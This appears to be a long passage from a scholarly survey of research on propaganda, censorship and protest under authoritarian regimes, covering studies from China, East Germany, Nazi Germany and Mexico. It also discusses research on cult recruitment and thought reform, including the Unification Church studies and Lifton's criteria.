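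They then surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2010. The staggered dates matter because students' attitudes might have changed over those years anyway. Suppose that trust in officials rises by 5 points between two successive year groups in a province that changed its textbooks between them, and by 2 points in a province that didn't. The 2 points are presumably due to nationwide changes, so the other 3 can be attributed to the textbooks. This reasoning fails if trust was already rising faster in the provinces that changed their textbooks early.

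The curriculum often worked. Cantoni and colleagues found that it gave students a more positive view of how China is governed, changed their views on democracy and made them more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. A survey also can't fully distinguish students who believed what they had read from those who had merely learned which answers were correct. Students at Peking University are an elite who got there by mastering the curriculum, so they may have absorbed more of it than most people do. But if Guriev and Treisman are right that the highly educated are the sharpest critics of authoritarian governments, a shift in this group is impressive.

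None of this shows that the students lost anything. Their more sceptical view of free markets may be right, and those who came to think better of their government may have learned something true about it.

The Nazi case is easier to judge, because what the schools taught was false and vicious. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used the German Social Survey, which asked people in 1996 and 2006 questions such as whether Jews exploit their status as victims for financial gain. Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. Age alone explains this poorly, because if people simply became more prejudiced as they got older, the oldest respondents would have been the most anti-Semitic. Selective survival could matter more, since someone born in 1910 had to reach 86 to answer the first round, and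 those who did may not have been typical.

The effect was greatest among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. So even children responded according to the prejudices around them, though a comparison of districts doesn't show that the children of anti-Semitic parents were the ones who changed. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably mattered more than radio or cinema, and suggest that people more readily accept what confirms their existing beliefs.

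The beliefs lasted through fifty years of democracy and open debate. Loyalty to a ruler might not last as long, because a bad government regularly gives its citizens reasons to reconsider, while prejudice against a small minority doesn't make daily life worse for most people.

### Western television in East Germany

The studies described so far all measure votes, opinions or violence against a minority. The evidence from East Germany is much closer to rebellion, because researchers can compare a survey from the regime's last winter with police records of the protests that followed.

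Most East Germans could watch West German television, which reported on East German politics in ways their own government would never have allowed. Many scholars assumed that this weakened the regime. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), from the American Journal of Political Science, offers a good argument for that view. It proposes that censorship backfires when people can use foreign media to catch the state lying, because people who realise they are being censored come to distrust the censor.

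Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested the assumption with a formerly secret survey that an East German youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents were mostly teenagers and young adults from eight districts. One of these, Dresden, had poor reception of West German television because it was far from the western transmitters and behind hills. There, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts.

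Across the whole sample, people who watched and people who didn't expressed nearly the same support for the regime. This comparison suffers from the problem of choice, however, because unhappy people may have gone to more trouble to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used location to estimate the effect. The simplest version of their method is

$$\text{effect of watching} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{other}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{Dresden}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{other}} - \bar{D}_{\text{Dresden}}}$$

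where

- $\bar{Y}$ is average support for the regime in each place;
- $\bar{D}$ is the share of people who watched at least occasionally.

About 97% of respondents outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with about 30% in Dresden. If support were 0.1 points higher outside Dresden, the effect of watching would be 0.1/0.67, or 0.15 points. Dividing by the difference in viewing rates corrects for incomplete exposure, as in the persuasion rate. The result applies to people who would watch with a signal but not without one, about 62% of the sample.

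Watching West German television *increased* support for the communist regime, the opposite of what most scholars expected. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimated the increase at 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. This is equivalent to one viewer in four or five moving up a step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree".

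Dresden, where reception was poor, resembled the other districts in housing, incomes, crime and much else, and it had voted much like them in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans moved across a county border about once in 64 years on average, so few can have moved for better reception. Respondents put unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn, but they may still have hidden their real opinions. This would distort the estimate only if people in Dresden did so to a different degree than people elsewhere. An earlier survey, from 1984, gave similar results, as did a comparison using Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception.

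Kern and Hainmueller considered two explanations for why capitalist television would help a communist government. West German programmes showed unemployment and drug abuse, which might have put viewers off the West. They also provided entertainment in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. The survey results favour the entertainment explanation. Watching raised people's satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It reduced their attachment to West Germany by less than half as much, and that effect could have been due to chance.

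If this is right, the regime benefited from contentment that had little to do with persuasion. A crime series made a viewer's evenings more bearable without presenting any argument for communism.

Applications to emigrate provide some evidence from behaviour too. An East German who applied could lose his job or be prosecuted, so few people did it lightly. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception of West German television had 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, and counties with full or partial reception had 2.82. But this comparison covers only 16 counties, and the pattern is much weaker across the country. Dresden had the highest rate in the sample in 1988, at 16.4 per 1,000, yet East Berlin, where people could easily watch West German television, came second with 11.8.

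Officials came to much the same view as Kern and Hainmueller. In 1961, party youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, the mayor and local party officials of Weissenberg were begging the state to let the town keep an illegal satellite dish. They reported that residents were "much more content" and had withdrawn every application to emigrate. But they were trying to save the dish, so they would have said something like this whether or not it was true. The Politburo (the party's top leadership) lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

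The survey could also mean that television did little for viewers and that people in Dresden resented missing what everyone else had. The angry letters about reception fit this reading just as well. If that reading is right, the lesson changes considerably, because people in a country where nobody can watch foreign television would have no such resentment to relieve.

### Television and the revolution of 1989

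Less than a year after the survey, crowds were demonstrating across East Germany and the Berlin Wall fell. Counties with reception should have seen fewer protests if television had kept people content enough to stay at home, and more if it had spread the news that protests elsewhere were succeeding. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* described a 2011 article in which Kern rejected the second view, which was the usual one.

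Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television*, studied the question again with better data. They calculated the television signal in each county from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters, then compared it with 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, taken largely from interior ministry and secret police records rather than newspapers. After allowing for more than 20 other differences between counties, they found no sign that television affected protest. In their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they report the same result before and after the Wall fell, and when they looked only at each county's first protest.

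This is probably the most important result in the section because it covers both attitudes and revolt. The television that apparently made young people more loyal to the regime in the winter of 1988–89 did not visibly protect it the following autumn. A modest gain in support may be too small to matter once protest becomes safe, as the threshold models predict.

The null result could have other explanations. Television could have made viewers more content while its news encouraged them to protest, and the two effects could have cancelled out. People without television could also have heard about the protests by telephone or from relatives, in which case television might have helped the revolution everywhere without causing differences between counties. Crabtree and colleagues tried to account for protest spreading between counties and for other sources of news, and still found no effect, but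 comparing counties cannot rule out an effect that all of them shared.

An earlier East German revolt, in June 1953, provides similar evidence. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass media and the diffusion of collective action in authoritarian regimes*, compared towns with stronger and weaker signals from RIAS, the American radio station in Berlin, and found no evidence that its broadcasts had spread the uprising. Protest had spread across the country extraordinarily fast, and observers in both East and West blamed the station. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff think social ties probably did more to spread it.

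Personal contact may also have mattered in 1989. In 1972, the East German government agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but it left tighter restrictions in some districts than in others. Stegmann (2018) compared places on either side of these boundaries. Districts with fewer restrictions received more visitors and had more protest during the transition to democracy. Perhaps a visiting relative is harder to treat as entertainment than a television programme. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the visitors' arguments, friendship or money made the difference.

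East Germany is unusual because it had thousands of local protests that researchers could count. Where nobody revolts, every county records zero protests, with or without propaganda, so researchers have nothing to compare. If a government's message reaches everybody, there is also no unreached area like Dresden to use as a comparison. This method therefore can't detect the most successful propaganda, which would reach a whole country and prevent a revolt that would otherwise have happened.

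### Listening alone and listening together

Broadcasts may affect people even when the content persuades nobody, because each listener knows that others are listening too. The studies above can't separate this effect from ordinary persuasion, since a radio signal delivers both at once. The political scientist Eric Arias separated the two in a field experiment in Mexico.

Violence against women was a serious problem in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Oaxaca. According to Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms*, Arias worked with a regional organisation in 2013 to produce an hour-long audio soap opera meant to change attitudes to this violence. Some residents received it on a CD to play at home, while others heard it publicly, for instance at a community meeting. Arias then surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

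Arias found that people who heard the story publicly became less accepting of violence against women and more supportive of gender equality, but found no evidence that it changed minds at home. If the story itself were responsible, it should have worked in both settings. The strike letter read aloud in the factory canteen would also work by being heard publicly.

The experiment was small, took place in one close-knit community, and relied on what people told an interviewer. Some of those who heard the programme in public may have learned which opinion was now respectable without changing their own. This hardly matters for the theory of revolt, since people's beliefs about what they can safely say are part of what keeps them quiet.

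Arias also found, unexpectedly, that people who heard the programme publicly became more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline, even though they now rejected it more firmly. Their position is roughly that of a citizen who despises her government but sees no point in marching against it.

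## Surveys, experiments and protest records in autocracies

Surveys can measure both a person's opinion of her government and her willingness to protest against it. If propaganda makes her less willing to protest without improving her opinion, it has discouraged her rather than won her over. Political scientists have looked for this pattern mostly in China.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

Haifeng Huang's theory treats crude propaganda as a *costly signal*, an action that reveals something about those who take it because others could not afford to. His argument goes roughly like this:

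1. Citizens can't see directly how strong their government is.
2. Filling every channel with official messages takes money, staff and obedient editors, which a strong government can supply more easily than a weak one.
3. Citizens who meet the same messages everywhere therefore conclude that the government is probably strong.
4. A strong government would crush a protest, so they stay at home, whatever they think of the messages.

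Suppose half of all governments are strong, and that 90% of strong governments but only 30% of weak ones can make every station carry the same dull news programme. A citizen who finds the programme on every channel should raise her estimate that the government is strong from 50% to 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it is weak. If she would protest only when that chance was at least 40%, she will stay at home, even if she believes nothing in the programme.

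Art can work in the same way. Trajan's Column in Rome has a frieze of 184 scenes from the emperor's wars, but people on the ground can make out only the lowest two spirals. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about Huang's article of the same title, quotes the historian Paul Veyne's view that the column impressed Romans by its presence and excess but conveyed almost no information.

The second step is the weakest. A government can inherit television stations and party newspapers from a stronger period and keep them running after its power has faded. The blog post mentions late Soviet rituals, which signalled that the party was permanent when it was about to lose power. In such a case, the signal deters people by misleading them about the regime's strength, though not about its merits.

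Huang's first test used the compulsory political education courses at a Chinese university. Students found them a nuisance, and only 8.0% of those he surveyed reported studying for them even somewhat actively. He measured how much of the course content each student could recall, and compared students with similar grades, family income and party membership. Those who recalled more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

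Comparing students by how much they remember of the lectures is a poor substitute for a randomized experiment. Those who remember more may be more cautious or obedient than classmates with the same grades, and so less likely to protest regardless of the lectures. The blog post also raises the possibility that they are better at judging how strong the government is.

An experiment avoids most of these problems. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working website in April 2016 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each saw a different piece of real *hard propaganda*, his term for crude, heavy-handed messages, and the fourth saw nothing. One piece was a poem by a state news editor idolising Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan pledging absolute loyalty to the Party. Another was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang,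 a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demands on the media. The last was a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a televised New Year gala that many Chinese had ridiculed.

Huang then asked everyone five questions about China, its government and its propaganda, including whether they wanted to move abroad. He also asked whether they would join a "collective walk", a common code word for a protest. The table shows how far each group differed from the control group, with all answers converted to a 0–100 scale.

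| Message | Average attitude to country and regime | Willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and photograph | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Editorial against Ren | −4.1 | −8.4 |
| Gala report | −1.1 | −5.9 |
| All three combined | −3.8 | −6.9 |

People who saw propaganda thought worse of the regime and were less willing to protest against it. These combined results are unlikely to be due to chance. Among the single messages, the poem's effect on attitudes is the most certain, while the gala report's could easily be due to chance. The combined drop of 4 points on the question specifically about the government could also be due to chance.

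The respondents criticised the government, which suggests that the propaganda did not simply frighten them into giving safe answers, since frightened people should have praised it. Fear may still have led some to deny wanting to protest, because admitting to a plan to protest is riskier than complaining.

It is also unclear whether the messages worked by displaying resources. The attack on Ren, who had recently lost his microblog account, showed readers what happens to critics, which is closer to a threat. *Propaganda as Protest Prevention* (2020), a preprint about another survey experiment in China, reports that when the government put negative labels on environmental protesters, people became less willing to protest, but their opinion of the protesters did not worsen. Readers may have taken the labels as a sign of what the government would punish. A show of strength is hard to separate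 from a threat in practice, because the government's strength matters to would-be protesters mainly as the ability to punish them.

### Soft propaganda and anger

*Soft propaganda* is subtler or more entertaining material that is meant to be believed, such as a television drama or a viral video. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from dramas, state newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The clips all carried nationalist messages, mainly about foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty.

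The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. Viewers also became more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. Signing is a real action, but it is easy and the government approves of it. The clips did not change viewers' opinion of the government's performance or their stated willingness to protest against it.

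In this experiment, the videos persuaded viewers but did not change protest. Someone who watches a drama in which Japanese soldiers burn a village may hate Japan more and still blame local officials for the price of housing. The experiment doesn't rule out a slower effect, because a few minutes of video can't reproduce years of watching such dramas. Over that time, viewers might come to see the Party as the nation's defender or pay less attention to problems at home.

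Television news can also change opinions on policy. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made videos that closely resembled Chinese state news and found that viewers moved towards the policies the videos supported, for up to 48 hours. Unlike Russian television in Ukraine, these videos had similar effects on people with different predispositions, perhaps because viewers had no strong opinions on the policies beforehand. The same people might not change their minds as easily about whether the Party should rule.

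In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people watched. Shen (2025) ran six survey experiments for *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* and found that propaganda affected people differently when they had chosen it themselves. An experiment with compulsory viewing may therefore be a good model of a political education class but not of an evening on social media.

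### Newspapers and the next day's protests

Records of actual protests avoid having to ask people what they would do. In *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies*, Carter and Carter (2021) collected over four million articles from state-run newspapers in 30 countries, measured how strongly they favoured the regime, and compared the results with protests on the following day. When pro-regime content rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary increase, the odds of a protest the next day were 15% lower.

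In a country with protests on 10% of days, this effect would lower that share to about 8.6%. The effect halved every five to ten days. With a half-life of a week, the 15% effect would fall below 1% after a month, so a regime that relied on it would have to keep renewing it.

The rapid fading isn't enough to establish how the propaganda works. It counts somewhat against signalling, because people who had learned that their government was strong might be expected to remember it for longer than a month. Carter and Carter point out that the effects of campaign advertisements in democracies fade at a very similar rate, so the pattern would also fit ordinary persuasion that people soon forget.

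The larger problem is that regimes choose what to publish and when. Suppose a newspaper praises the president most heavily in the week of a national holiday, when many workers are with their families and extra police are on the streets. Protests will be rare that week, and the praise will seem to have prevented them. If the newspaper instead increases its praise whenever the secret police expect trouble, propaganda will seem to cause protests. Carter and Carter (2023) acknowledge this problem in *Propaganda and Protest* and try several estimation methods, which give a somewhat smaller reduction in the odds of protest, 10%.

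A study of China, summarised by Democracy Chronicles, tests whether threats in a state newspaper reduce protest. It covers all 164,707 articles that the state-run *Workers' Daily* published between 2009 and 2016. Threats of repression appeared mainly around the anniversaries of separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang. Workers on the other side of the country read the same threats, although the anniversaries had nothing to do with their own grievances. If protests near them became rarer on those dates, the threats may be the reason. Using this approach, the study finds that threats reduced protest substantially.

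This works only if the anniversaries don't affect protest in other ways. If the authorities also put police across the country on alert for those dates, the police, rather than the articles, might have reduced protest. Since the articles threatened repression, the result is better evidence that they frightened people than that they persuaded them.

### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

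If propaganda and censorship keep people loyal, removing some censorship should change their minds. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. Of these students, 331 already had software to bypass the blocks on foreign websites. Chen and Yang gave two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, a free subscription to such a tool for 18 months and recorded which foreign sites they visited.

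Free access alone had almost no effect. According to a 2018 draft of the article, only 55% of students who received free access without further encouragement activated the tool, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated their account. Even the tool's active users spent virtually no time on blocked foreign news sites, preferring Google, YouTube and social media.

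Chen and Yang also encouraged a random subgroup to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from domestic coverage, but students hardly responded. For the next two months they added four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. During the quizzes, students in this group who had activated the tool read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

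Students who had received both access and encouragement kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students who had received access alone. In the week that the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became public, they read for more than twice their average time. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it.

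Fear probably does not explain the initial lack of interest, because a frightened student would be unlikely to risk punishment for $2.50. Most participants also used the tool to look at pornography at least once, although they knew it logged their browsing. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how useful foreign news would be until they had read some.

After this reading, students with access and encouragement knew more about censored events, trusted the government less, were less satisfied with its performance and more often wanted China's institutions to change. They also became more pessimistic about economic growth. This pessimism was probably sincere, because Chen and Yang paid for accurate forecasts. On an index of all the outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

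But they were no more likely to protest. Instead, more of them planned to leave China for graduate school abroad. Huang's participants also became keener to move abroad after seeing hard propaganda, by nearly 5 points on the 100-point scale. A person can get away from a government she dislikes without waiting for anyone else to act, and her leaving removes a potential protester from the country.

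News also spread slowly between students. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model of the student population. In this model, giving many more students free access leaves most of them uninformed, while giving everyone both access and encouragement eventually informs nearly all of them. The model assumes that the government doesn't react, but a government that noticed the change would probably block the tools.

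A censor can therefore tolerate leaks as long as most people don't look for them. The experiment also shows that a public may become better informed and more critical without moving closer to rebellion, at least within 18 months. Kuran's theory of preference falsification would predict this result if each student still expected the others to stay quiet.

### When news of a bigger march keeps people at home

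In the threshold model, people become more willing to protest as they expect a larger turnout. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* on participants in Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July.

A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other survey participants they thought planned to go. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. The three surveys were completed by 1,234 students, 833 of whom had received the figure.

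Most students had guessed too low, at about 8% on average, and learned from the figure that the march was more popular than they thought. The rest had guessed too high, at about 36%, and learned that it was less popular. Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately because averaging over everyone would have mixed their reactions.

Students who learned that more people were planning to march than they had thought came to expect a higher turnout, and then became less likely to go themselves. Those who learned that fewer people were planning to march became more likely to go. This is much closer to the free-rider problem than to a simple threshold model, which predicts the opposite. A student who expects a large crowd can leave the protest to others, but she may feel needed if she expects a small one.

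Cantoni and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since more public-spirited students were more likely to march, even among those with similar politics. They suggest two other reasons. First, students believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Second, marching in a small crowd may be a better way for students to show their friends that they are committed. Those who marched after learning that the crowd would be smaller than expected had friends with more extreme views than other marchers' friends did.

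If people generally behaved like this, propaganda claiming that nobody supports the opposition could backfire by convincing the opposition's supporters that they were needed. But the 2016 Hong Kong march was a special case, because the government largely tolerated it and anyone who missed it could go the next year. Cantoni and colleagues think that people may well wait for others when a single, decisive protest will either bring down a dictator or end with the movement crushed. The two patterns could also occur in the same person. She might need to expect 10,000 others before she feels safe, but lose interest once she expects 500,000 and thinks they can manage without her.

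Other people's opinions can also discourage dissent. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* reports an online experiment in China in which videos changed people's willingness to send feedback about a law. When the researchers told participants how negatively others viewed the law's critics, the videos' effect disappeared. Sending feedback is far from revolt, but the result suggests that people care about what others will think of them as well as how many others will protest.

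### Finding out what people hide

Most of this evidence depends on people answering researchers honestly when an honest answer could get them into trouble. A *list experiment* tries to make honesty safer by asking each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

Suppose researchers show 500 people three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.4. They show another 500 people the same three statements plus "I would like a different government", and the average is 1.6. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.2 must come from the added statement, so about 20% of people agree with it. Only those who agree with all four statements have revealed their opinion. If only 8% say yes when asked directly, about 12% seem to be hiding their view.

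This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The true figure could then be 8%, which would mean that nobody was hiding anything.

Chen and Yang used a list experiment to check whether their students were censoring themselves, with "I completely trust the central government of China" as the sensitive statement. The experiment implied that 69.7% did not completely trust it, and 68.9% said so when asked directly. The similarity is reassuring, but their statistical test implies a margin of about 8 points either way. Disagreeing with the statement is also a weak form of dissent, because a fairly loyal citizen might hesitate to say that she trusts any government *completely*.

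In the best-known use of list experiments, Timothy Frye and colleagues surveyed Russians about Vladimir Putin in early 2015, when polls showed extremely high approval. They estimated his support at roughly 80%, within 10 points of the answers to direct questions, and concluded that his popularity was largely real. Their later list experiments, from late 2020 to mid-2022, suggested that he was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls implied.

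This may have reflected growing fear, but a gap between a list and a direct question can come from a fault in the method rather than from hidden dissent. Frye and colleagues had also tested lists about matters on which people had little reason to lie, and those estimates were too low as well, perhaps because people undercount when a list gets longer. Putin may therefore have been as popular as direct answers implied, but the later surveys could not confirm it.

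The same caution applies when a list experiment shows no effect, because the method is imprecise and could easily miss a change of a few points. According to CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, Carter and Carter used one in China and found no evidence that propaganda had changed people's beliefs, although propaganda could make people less willing to protest by reminding them to be afraid. This fits Huang's results.

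Even if people answer a survey honestly, they may not do what they say. Someone who says in an anonymous survey that she is willing to take part hasn't yet had to face the police or explain her absence to her employer. The Hong Kong students seem to have understood this, since on average they guessed that about 16% of the others were planning to march and that about 14% would actually do so. The researchers' turnout figures also rely on what the students reported two weeks later, although list experiments suggested that the students were willing to be open about their politics.

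Students were also the subjects of three of the main studies, and Huang's online sample was younger and better educated than the Chinese population. Chen and Yang defend studying elite students by arguing that they are often at the centre of movements against authoritarian governments, but concede that they may have more to gain from the existing system than most people do. A garment worker with no savings may react to the same broadcast very differently from a student who can leave for a foreign university.

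## Cult recruitment and thought reform: case studies, follow-ups and conformity experiments

The participants in Huang's experiment saw one piece of propaganda and then went back to their own friends and websites. A high-control group regulates whom its members see and what they read, and may do so without a break for months or years. If persuasion can make people obey against their own interests, it should work especially well in such a group.

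### How a recruit becomes a member

Former members and researchers describe a similar sequence of steps in many groups, though few groups use all of them. Much of the evidence concerns the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Outsiders called its members Moonies.

1. *Friendly approach.* Someone invites the recruit to a dinner or a weekend workshop, where the hosts praise him and never leave him alone. According to The Spectator (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker heard in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The hosts may not say which group they belong to.
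2. *Isolation from outside ties.* The recruit goes to stay with the group. The New York Review of Books describes the case of Chris Edwards, who could phone home only with a member's ear close to his own. The only cards he could send had pictures of clowns and puppies on them.
3. *Control of information.* Lectures fill the day, and leaders discourage conversation about anything else.
4. *Confession.* The recruit tells the group about his past wrongs and present doubts. He learns to treat a doubt as a personal failing, and the leaders learn who is wavering.
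5. *Rising commitments.* A weekend becomes a week, and then a month. In his fourth week, Edwards pledged himself completely and was proud of indoctrinating newcomers. Barely six weeks after his first dinner, he was working for the church full time.
6. *A high price for leaving.* By now the member may have given up his job, his savings and most of his friends. Some groups shun anyone who leaves, and a few use violence. The pressure can start early. One visitor to a seven-day workshop in Barrytown, New York, recalled that his hosts promised to call him a taxi but never did. When he called one himself, his backpack disappeared until he threatened to sue.

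Many of these accounts come from people who left, and how they left affects what they say. From the early 1970s, some parents hired *deprogrammers*, who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced the group. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed several studies in which deprogrammed members condemned their old group much more harshly than those who had left on their own. Deprogrammers had worked on 70% of the 426 former members in one survey, but 13% of the 301 in another.

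### Lifton, Schein and Hassan

The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English around 1950 to describe how the Chinese Communists indoctrinated people. The Communists' own term translates as "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) identified two parts of the process. In *confession*, a person exposes and renounces his past and present "evil". In *re-education*, the authorities remake him as a good Communist.

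From his interviews, Lifton drew eight criteria for judging how far any environment resembles thought reform.

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | Leaders control what members hear and whom they talk to |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or divinely planned |
| Demand for purity | Members must strive for a perfection that nobody can reach |
| Cult of confession | Members must keep confessing, if necessary to things they did not do |
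| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and supposedly scientific |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases take the place of argument |
| Doctrine over person | If a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist |

Lifton based these criteria on interviews with 15 Chinese intellectuals and 25 Western civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. Five of the Westerners were American, and more than half were missionaries. Some later accounts wrongly describe the 25 as American prisoners of war, perhaps because Lifton had earlier helped to examine American prisoners returning from Korea.

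He interviewed most of the Westerners for 15 to 20 hours, often within days of their release, and saw many of them again three or four years later. Their accounts were unusually detailed and fresh, but he had no comparison group. The Chinese he met were mostly refugees. Many had left because they reacted badly to thought reform, and the people it had persuaded were presumably still in China.

In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that deprogrammers were using the chapter on his criteria to change cult members' minds, and that cult leaders were studying it to argue that their groups were different.

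In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Curtis Barker (not the sociologist) studied American civilians who had been in the same prisons. Some came home insisting that they really had been spies and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, although there was no evidence of spying and their treatment had been brutal. In the process the researchers called *coercive persuasion*, captors first break down a prisoner's confidence in his old beliefs and his idea of himself, then offer new beliefs, and finally reward him for holding them. He can't avoid the argument because he can't leave. In the terms used earlier, this combines manipulation with coercion.

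The researchers interviewed 15 people, choosing some who had resisted and some who had given in, so the sample can't show how often the method works. They reported that only a small percentage of the imprisoned American civilians seemed to have been converted.

Schein had also interviewed soldiers released from the Korean camps. He concluded that the indoctrination was not very effective, but the social control was. The Chinese undermined the prisoners' relationships with one another, for instance by separating leaders from their men and recruiting informers. Many prisoners then collaborated without changing their political beliefs. Social control of this kind may be enough for a ruler who wants only obedience.

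The third model, BITE, comes from Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church. The letters stand for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Leaders might, for example, regulate sleep, forbid critical books, teach members to silence doubts with a slogan, and make them afraid of leaving. Hassan drew on Lifton's work as well as his own experience. In his introduction to *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*, an extract he republished from Lifton's 1961 book, he says the book was instrumental in his deprogramming in 1976.

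Hassan's 2020 doctoral dissertation was the first quantitative test of the BITE model. A checklist like this can describe harmful groups accurately without showing which items keep members from leaving. A strict convent or a military training camp might also score highly on several items.

### How many people join and stay

Lifton rejected the popular image of brainwashing as an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical" way of controlling the mind. The numbers support him.

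At the end of the Korean War, prisoners on both sides could refuse to go home. According to Korean War Online, 23 Americans initially refused, but two changed their minds. About 4,400 Americans returned, so roughly one surviving prisoner in 210 stayed with the Communists. One Briton and 325 South Koreans also stayed, according to Anzac Portal's *Other prisoners*.

About 22,600 Chinese and Korean prisoners of the United Nations forces initially refused to return to Communist rule, far more than the number of prisoners held by the Communist side who refused to go home. *The Hijacked War* reports that two-thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners ended up in Taiwan. If refusing to return proved brainwashing, the United Nations camps would have been much more effective at it than the Chinese ones. Many of these prisoners may have refused because they already disliked the Communists or feared what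 would happen to them at home.

The Unification Church allows a test of thought reform on people who were not imprisoned. Barker became interested when the church invited her to a conference. She later obtained independent funding and a list of the British membership. She chose people from the list at random and interviewed them, usually for eight hours or more. Field reports in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* that Barker also used questionnaires from 224 British members and 217 people who had attended workshops.

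Barker then tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to the Spectator's review of her book on the study, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

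*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day sequence of workshops in the United States. Of these, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined.

Hardly any of these people would have become full-time missionaries without a workshop, so the persuasion rate was roughly 9% or 10%. The canvassers in New Haven had a rate of about 16%, but they were only asking people to vote. The workshop guests had volunteered to spend a weekend with the church, so the rate among people in general would surely be much lower.

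Defenders of mind-control theory reply that nobody said mind control worked on everyone. They find it remarkable that about 4% of guests were still members two years after a short workshop. By comparison, they estimate that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the preacher Billy Graham's rallies, and those people went back to their ordinary jobs.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a low rate makes the workshops harmless. But anyone who gives it can no longer claim that the techniques are irresistible, which was the reason for kidnapping members to free them. Barker found that many of the kidnapped members went back to their group, more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents.

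The sociologists Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent offered a better defence by arguing that brainwashing explains why people stay rather than why they join. On this view, the group gradually makes leaving harder. Barker's figures count against a strong version of this idea, since most joiners did leave, but they don't show whether the few who remained were content or trapped.

### The dispute over the 1987 report

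In the 1980s, the American Psychological Association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. Margaret Singer, a psychologist and prominent supporter of the brainwashing theory, led it. Two outside experts and two members of an association board reviewed the task force's report. In a memo dated 11 May 1987, the board declined to accept the report because it lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the association required (American Psychological Association, 1987).

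Opponents of brainwashing theory treated the memo as a rejection of the theory itself. ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes the website of CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, as saying that the association had declared the theory unscientific and that academics were no longer really divided on the question.

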